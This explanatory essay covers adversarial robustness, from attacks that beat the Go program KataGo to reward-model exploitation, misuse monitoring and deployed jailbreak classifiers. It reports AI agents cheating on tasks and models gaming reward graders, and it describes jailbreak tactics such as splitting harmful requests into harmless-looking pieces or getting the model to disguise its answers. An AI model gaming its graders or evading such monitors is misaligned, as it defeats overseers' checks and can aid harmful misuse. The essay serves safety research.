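| Training on attacked positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
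| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | About 490% |

The gift attack was new and did not involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. More search reduces the success of the gift attack faster than that of the best cyclic attacks.

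In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to its training. Another cyclic attacker, using a larger and longer ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds of retraining gave partial protection. The final version could beat every attacker it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But that attacker started from an early version that did not use rings, and it still found a cyclic attack. The attacks differed mainly in details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against them more or less one by one.

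The transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to convolutional networks. Even the original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The result is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, according to FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page, and had far less training than KataGo. The attack also took a relatively large amount of compute. Adapting the attacker took about three-quarters as much as training the transformer program, on top of the even larger amount already used to train the attacker against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

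Encouragingly, they found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. A large enough collection of attacks might therefore make KataGo robust, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which an agent fails and doesn't require training an attacker. If it worked on Go, it could reduce the compute needed to build such a collection. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited KataGo as an example of an exploitable program.

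### From Go to general AI systems

The Go results show that high capability in a domain does not guarantee robustness there. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since an attacker has few legal moves and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attack. Capability still matters, since more search made KataGo harder to beat. The defences also made successful attacks harder.

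KataGo still chose moves for their estimated chance of winning, but its estimates were badly wrong, so the results do not show a program pursuing the wrong goal. In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure, like most of those in Redwood's project. A version of KataGo that evaluated rings of stones correctly would avoid the cyclic attack with no change to its goal.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the attack as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Liberties are among the first things a beginner learns, yet KataGo apparently learned a substitute that matches the real concept in almost every normal game. Wu replied that the substitute may be easier for a network to compute, and that normal games contain too few large rings to correct it. Another commenter thought the program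 had almost learned the right concept. If Wu is right, a model can pass nearly every test of a human concept and still have learned a different one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify a goal using such concepts.

People disagree about how much we can learn about general models from a Go program. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, argued in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that if researchers can't solve the problem in Go, they have little chance of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the results some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably.

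However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Some researchers who study multi-agent games were unimpressed by the attack because it was already textbook knowledge that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The Go team replied that most machine learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. That justifies the experiment, but the weakness may still be a problem with self-play rather than with capable AI in general. Training methods designed to produce less exploitable strategies have worked in poker and Stratego, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying similar ones in Go. Attackers also benefit from practising against a frozen opponent, and might lose that advantage against a system that keeps updating its defences.

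Direct tests on language models are better evidence about general systems, and they show a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against another model that generated attacks. The success rate of PAIR, an automated method that rewrites harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, fell from 45% to 7.2%, and that of GCG, another automated attack, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training helped considerably, but attacks adapted to the new model still sometimes worked.

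### Whether the programs are superhuman

The same LessWrong post argued that a program strong human players can beat is probably not superhuman. One commenter objected that people had needed a computer to find the winning strategy, and that finding it took a substantial fraction of KataGo's training compute. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins. Pelrine had also learned a general strategy he could apply in new positions, rather than a list of moves to repeat.

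Gleave now prefers the label "typically superhuman", and Wu now says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. These descriptions fit the evidence better than either extreme, because KataGo does beat the best professionals in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called *human robustness*. A program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring.

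## Models that train, check or guard other models

KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones did no harm beyond lost games. A similar error could do more harm in a *helper model*, which developers use to train, check or guard another model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI's March 2023 agenda, argues that most methods for aligning advanced AI rely on helpers, that these helpers will have exploitable errors, and that training often pushes the main model towards those errors. The helper's failure may be benign in Christiano's sense, since the helper is only making a mistake, but it can train a capable main model to pursue the wrong goal.

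### How training exploits a reward model

Developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores because having a person judge every answer would be slow and expensive. If the reward model overrates answers that sound confident, those answers get high scores whenever the chatbot happens to give them, and training makes them more likely. The chatbot ends up exploiting the mistake even though nobody searched for it. FAR AI notes that many algorithms for building adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they defeat, so the chatbot doesn't have to be sophisticated for this to happen.

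Some reward models have given high scores to gibberish. Developers limit the problem by penalising the chatbot for drifting too far from the model it started as. In the usual version, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and the original model give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Raising the probability of a nonsense answer from one in a million to one in ten costs about 11.5β, so it pays only if the reward model overrates the answer by roughly that much. The penalty also holds back real improvements that the original model would rarely have produced.

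FAR AI rated five kinds of alignment method by how able the main model would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have. The ratings are subjective:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
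| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone, for example by having models debate each other. This protects against tricks that fool only the person, but the main model still trains on the verdict, so it is rewarded for any trick that fools both the person and the AI assistant. Imitation learning trains a model to copy human demonstrations, which gives it little incentive to fool anything, but its performance levels off at around human level. Iterated amplification is meant to get past that limit by letting such a model send questions to copies of itself. The model has a good incentive to avoid questions that would confuse its copies. However, it has good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could corrupt all the reasoning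 built on it.

Auditing tools, such as software that inspects a network for signs of deception, don't give the main model a score to maximise. But developers will be reluctant to discard an expensive model because it failed one check. If they adjust the training and retry until a model passes, they may select one that fools the tool. FAR AI cites a 2017 result by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues as a precedent. Networks trained on slightly altered inputs resisted the usual attacks, but adversarial examples built against a different network still fooled them.

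FAR AI gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before *transformative AI* (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society), 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR AI thought a late solution was most likely because advanced AI would bring more money and automated research to the problem. It also pointed to cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades before defenders pulled ahead. FAR AI made these judgments in 2023, after ten years of slow progress on image classifiers. Taken at face value, they imply an 80% chance that helper models will still be exploitable when developers need them to align the first transformative systems.

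FAR AI was much less worried about weaknesses in the main model. An aligned system that attackers can exploit need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself enough to remove the weakness. It may, however, be unable to hold misaligned systems in check. FAR AI also doubted that robustness research was the best response, since many people already worked on it and had made only modest progress. It preferred alignment methods that tolerate faulty helper models. Developers could stop the main model from querying its auditors, or run several very different checks so that one trick is unlikely to beat them all. They could also return the main model to an earlier version whenever they correct the reward model. The reward model would then only have to withstand each trick the second time it appeared.

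### The dispute over squiggles

Better training would solve much of this problem if it could remove a helper's errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Christiano in 2018 about whether it could. Yudkowsky argued that a network trained on human labels learns roughly the intended rule, but with "weird squiggles", the kind of error that adversarial examples reveal. He did not expect any reasonable amount of extra computing power to remove them. He also thought powerful AI would encounter them often, because a system that searches hard for the best plan finds unusual plans, where the learned rule and the intended rule are most likely to differ.

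Christiano replied that alignment methods don't have to work the first time. Researchers can fail repeatedly on small systems, where failure does no harm, and a method that eventually works may keep working as systems grow. He compared this to a cryptography library, which needs only larger security settings as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't.

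Later experiments on images give Christiano some support. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small alterations to photographs, then searched for larger alterations that still changed the classifiers' answers. On their scale, two photographs typically differ by about 130, and the alterations measured at most 30. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds changed their answers too, whereas random alterations of the same size had no effect. The attacks now worked by making one animal look like another, rather than by exploiting quirks that only the network had. A 2024 essay on the dispute took this as a clue that researchers may be able to remove such quirks after all, perhaps with much more computation.

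Adversarial training would be hard to apply to a reward model. It works on images because a tiny change to a picture doesn't change what it shows, so a computer can generate and label new examples by itself. No such rule exists for plans or advice, so a person would have to judge each example, which is slow and prone to mistakes.

Stanislav Fort, who researches image robustness, regards the problem as a small version of alignment. In both cases, people try to teach a machine a judgment that they can make but cannot write down. The machine agrees with them on almost every input, so random tests practically never find a disagreement, but there are so many disagreements that an attacker finds them easily. Fort thinks adversarial training can't keep up because it removes them one at a time. He reports that a design inspired by biology matched or beat the best robustness results using a hundredth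 to a thousandth of the computation. He wants researchers to solve the image problem first, since it is easier and has established tests. As a warning, he quotes Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, who told a 2024 AI safety workshop that his field "wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

The comparison fits reward models well because their purpose is to reproduce human judgment. It fits deceptive alignment less well, since a deceptive model may understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

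### Correcting the reward model during training

Critics of the helper-model argument object that a reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the main model currently gives. If the main model starts to exploit an error, people will see the strange answers, mark them down and retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less. One critic added that an exploited reward model would mostly make the product worse, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix this early.

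A defender of the argument gave two replies. First, the amount of feedback needed might become unmanageable if people have to correct most errors individually, particularly once developers want a model to outperform the people whose work it learned from. Second, a single period of rewarding the wrong behaviour might create a part of the model that works against its developers' interests, and later corrections could either remove that part or train it to hide better. FAR AI adds that people are fallible judges, citing a training run in which a system learned to look as though it had grasped an object.

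The disagreement is therefore about whether exploiting a grader is a temporary defect or a habit that survives correction and grows more dangerous. Recent evidence shows at least that the defect has lasted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper, that language models used as judges still fall short of human judgment and may be open to attack themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In November 2026 it reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Commercial pressure has evidently not eliminated such behaviour, although a model that cheats on a task is not necessarily exploiting the grader that trained it.

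Christiano now considers the problem urgent. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A takeover would require further steps, which the cheating rates do not measure.

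### Misuse and imperfect monitoring

A robustness failure could also help a person who wants to cause a catastrophe. A proponent of robustness research argued in 2023 that future models may know enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for this kind of help, but jailbreaks get past the refusals, and a second model that watches for dangerous requests may be just as easy to fool. Users of downloadable models can train the refusals away, so the argument assumes that companies' closed models are more dangerous than the downloadable ones. It also assumes that malicious people will have access to the closed models.

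Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with most of this but thought existing models might be robust enough. In his view, a would-be bioterrorist would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of queries. A company could remove biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate, closely watched model to people who need it. Automated monitors would rank the queries to that model, and human reviewers would read the most suspicious 0.1%.

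To show how weak the monitors could be, Greenblatt supposed that an attack takes 100 queries and that the company has only a 5% chance of catching each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of catching the user before the attack is complete is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A 0.6% chance of getting through is reassuring if few people try, but with 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Greenblatt anticipated this problem. If more than three investigations into suspected weapon-making were open at once, he would have the company withdraw the model or pay for enough human review to cut the failure rate by a factor of five. If all 200 attempts faced this stricter review, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 21%. Without the stricter review, monitors that caught 9.4% of dangerous queries instead of 5% would lower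 that chance from 70% to about 1%.

The independence assumption is harder to defend, because someone who finds a disguise that works will use it again. In the extreme case, a disguise either works on all 100 queries or fails on all of them, and the chance of catching the user falls to 5%. To prevent attackers from practising, Greenblatt proposes that the company combine several monitors and ban users, or report them to the police, before they can learn which disguises failed. The Go attackers, by contrast, could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Greenblatt would also have red teams of biologists and language-model experts try to get about 50 varied queries past the system, and would accept it only if it was very likely to catch them.

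The proponent replied that weak monitors leave more work for people. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and a person spends 15 seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 75 minutes. At $15 an hour, that costs $18.75 out of a $20 subscription. A monitor that could reliably clear 99% of queries as safe would cut that cost by 99%. The proponent accepted that models of the time could probably meet Greenblatt's 5% requirement, but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole system and that attacks might improve.

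Greenblatt also doubted that many people should prioritize misuse. He expected large-scale cybercrime or persuasion to take so many queries that society would notice and restrict access before the worst damage. Biological weapons might take far fewer, but he suspected that laboratory work would remain an obstacle and that few competent people want to kill on a large scale. He acknowledged that many people who know more about the subject disagree. The proponent wanted robustness to make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

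### How deployed classifiers have fared

Companies have since adopted much of what Greenblatt described. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists monitoring, access control and training data filtering among developers' current safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of such monitoring at Anthropic. The company wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and permissible content in ordinary language, then used it to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers. One screens users' prompts, and the other screens the model's answers as they appear. The main aim was to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that work on many different queries, which are the reusable disguises that would invalidate Greenblatt's calculation. Anthropic's public announcement, also titled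 *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a contest in which 183 people tried to break a prototype. They could use any jailbreaking technique, but to count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, though participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The system added 23.7% to computing costs. Its main weakness was that each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. Some attackers exploited this by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others by getting the model to disguise its answer.

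*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement that reads prompts and answers together. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little computation, screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Certain techniques cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced it less, so attackers may find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

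On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its later model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but suspected that perfect resistance was not yet possible for any model. The government lifted the controls within three weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

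Independent tests suggest that safeguards vary widely in strength between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported FAR AI's estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so one company's good classifier gives the public limited protection.

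Gray Swan found in November 2026 that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 tries against the first model and 50 against the second. Greenblatt's bans matter because repeated attempts raise the odds of success, although one success falls far short of the sustained help he thought an attacker would need.

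Progress on classifiers is less reassuring about reward models. A company can ban a person who keeps attacking a classifier, and it can keep its defences secret. But in training, the reward model must repeatedly score the main model's answers, and every score provides information about which answers score well. A classifier that resists 198,000 human attempts could still fail if developers trained a model directly against it.

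### The difficulty of measuring progress

Researchers also disagree about whether they can measure robustness in language models well enough to improve it. Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. In the classic image problem, an attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. With language models, almost any text can be an attack, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated attacks found the worst cases for image classifiers more reliably than people did, but in 2025 people were still better at attacking language models, so developers could not rely on automated attacks to test a defence. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

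Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They point out that some benchmarks count copyright violations as robustness failures, even when developers never trained the model to avoid copying. A poor score may reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack. They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on open models that other researchers can examine. Rando and colleagues also want scientific work to focus on narrow, well-defined problems, but they still see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear.

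Rando and colleagues acknowledge some more hopeful views. One is that stopping a jailbreak may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, because the developer only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context. Another is that a combination of imperfect defences may be secure enough in practice, which is essentially Greenblatt's position.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. The scheme resembles the severity scores that security specialists give to software flaws. It would help developers decide which known jailbreaks to fix first, but it cannot measure how many remain undiscovered.
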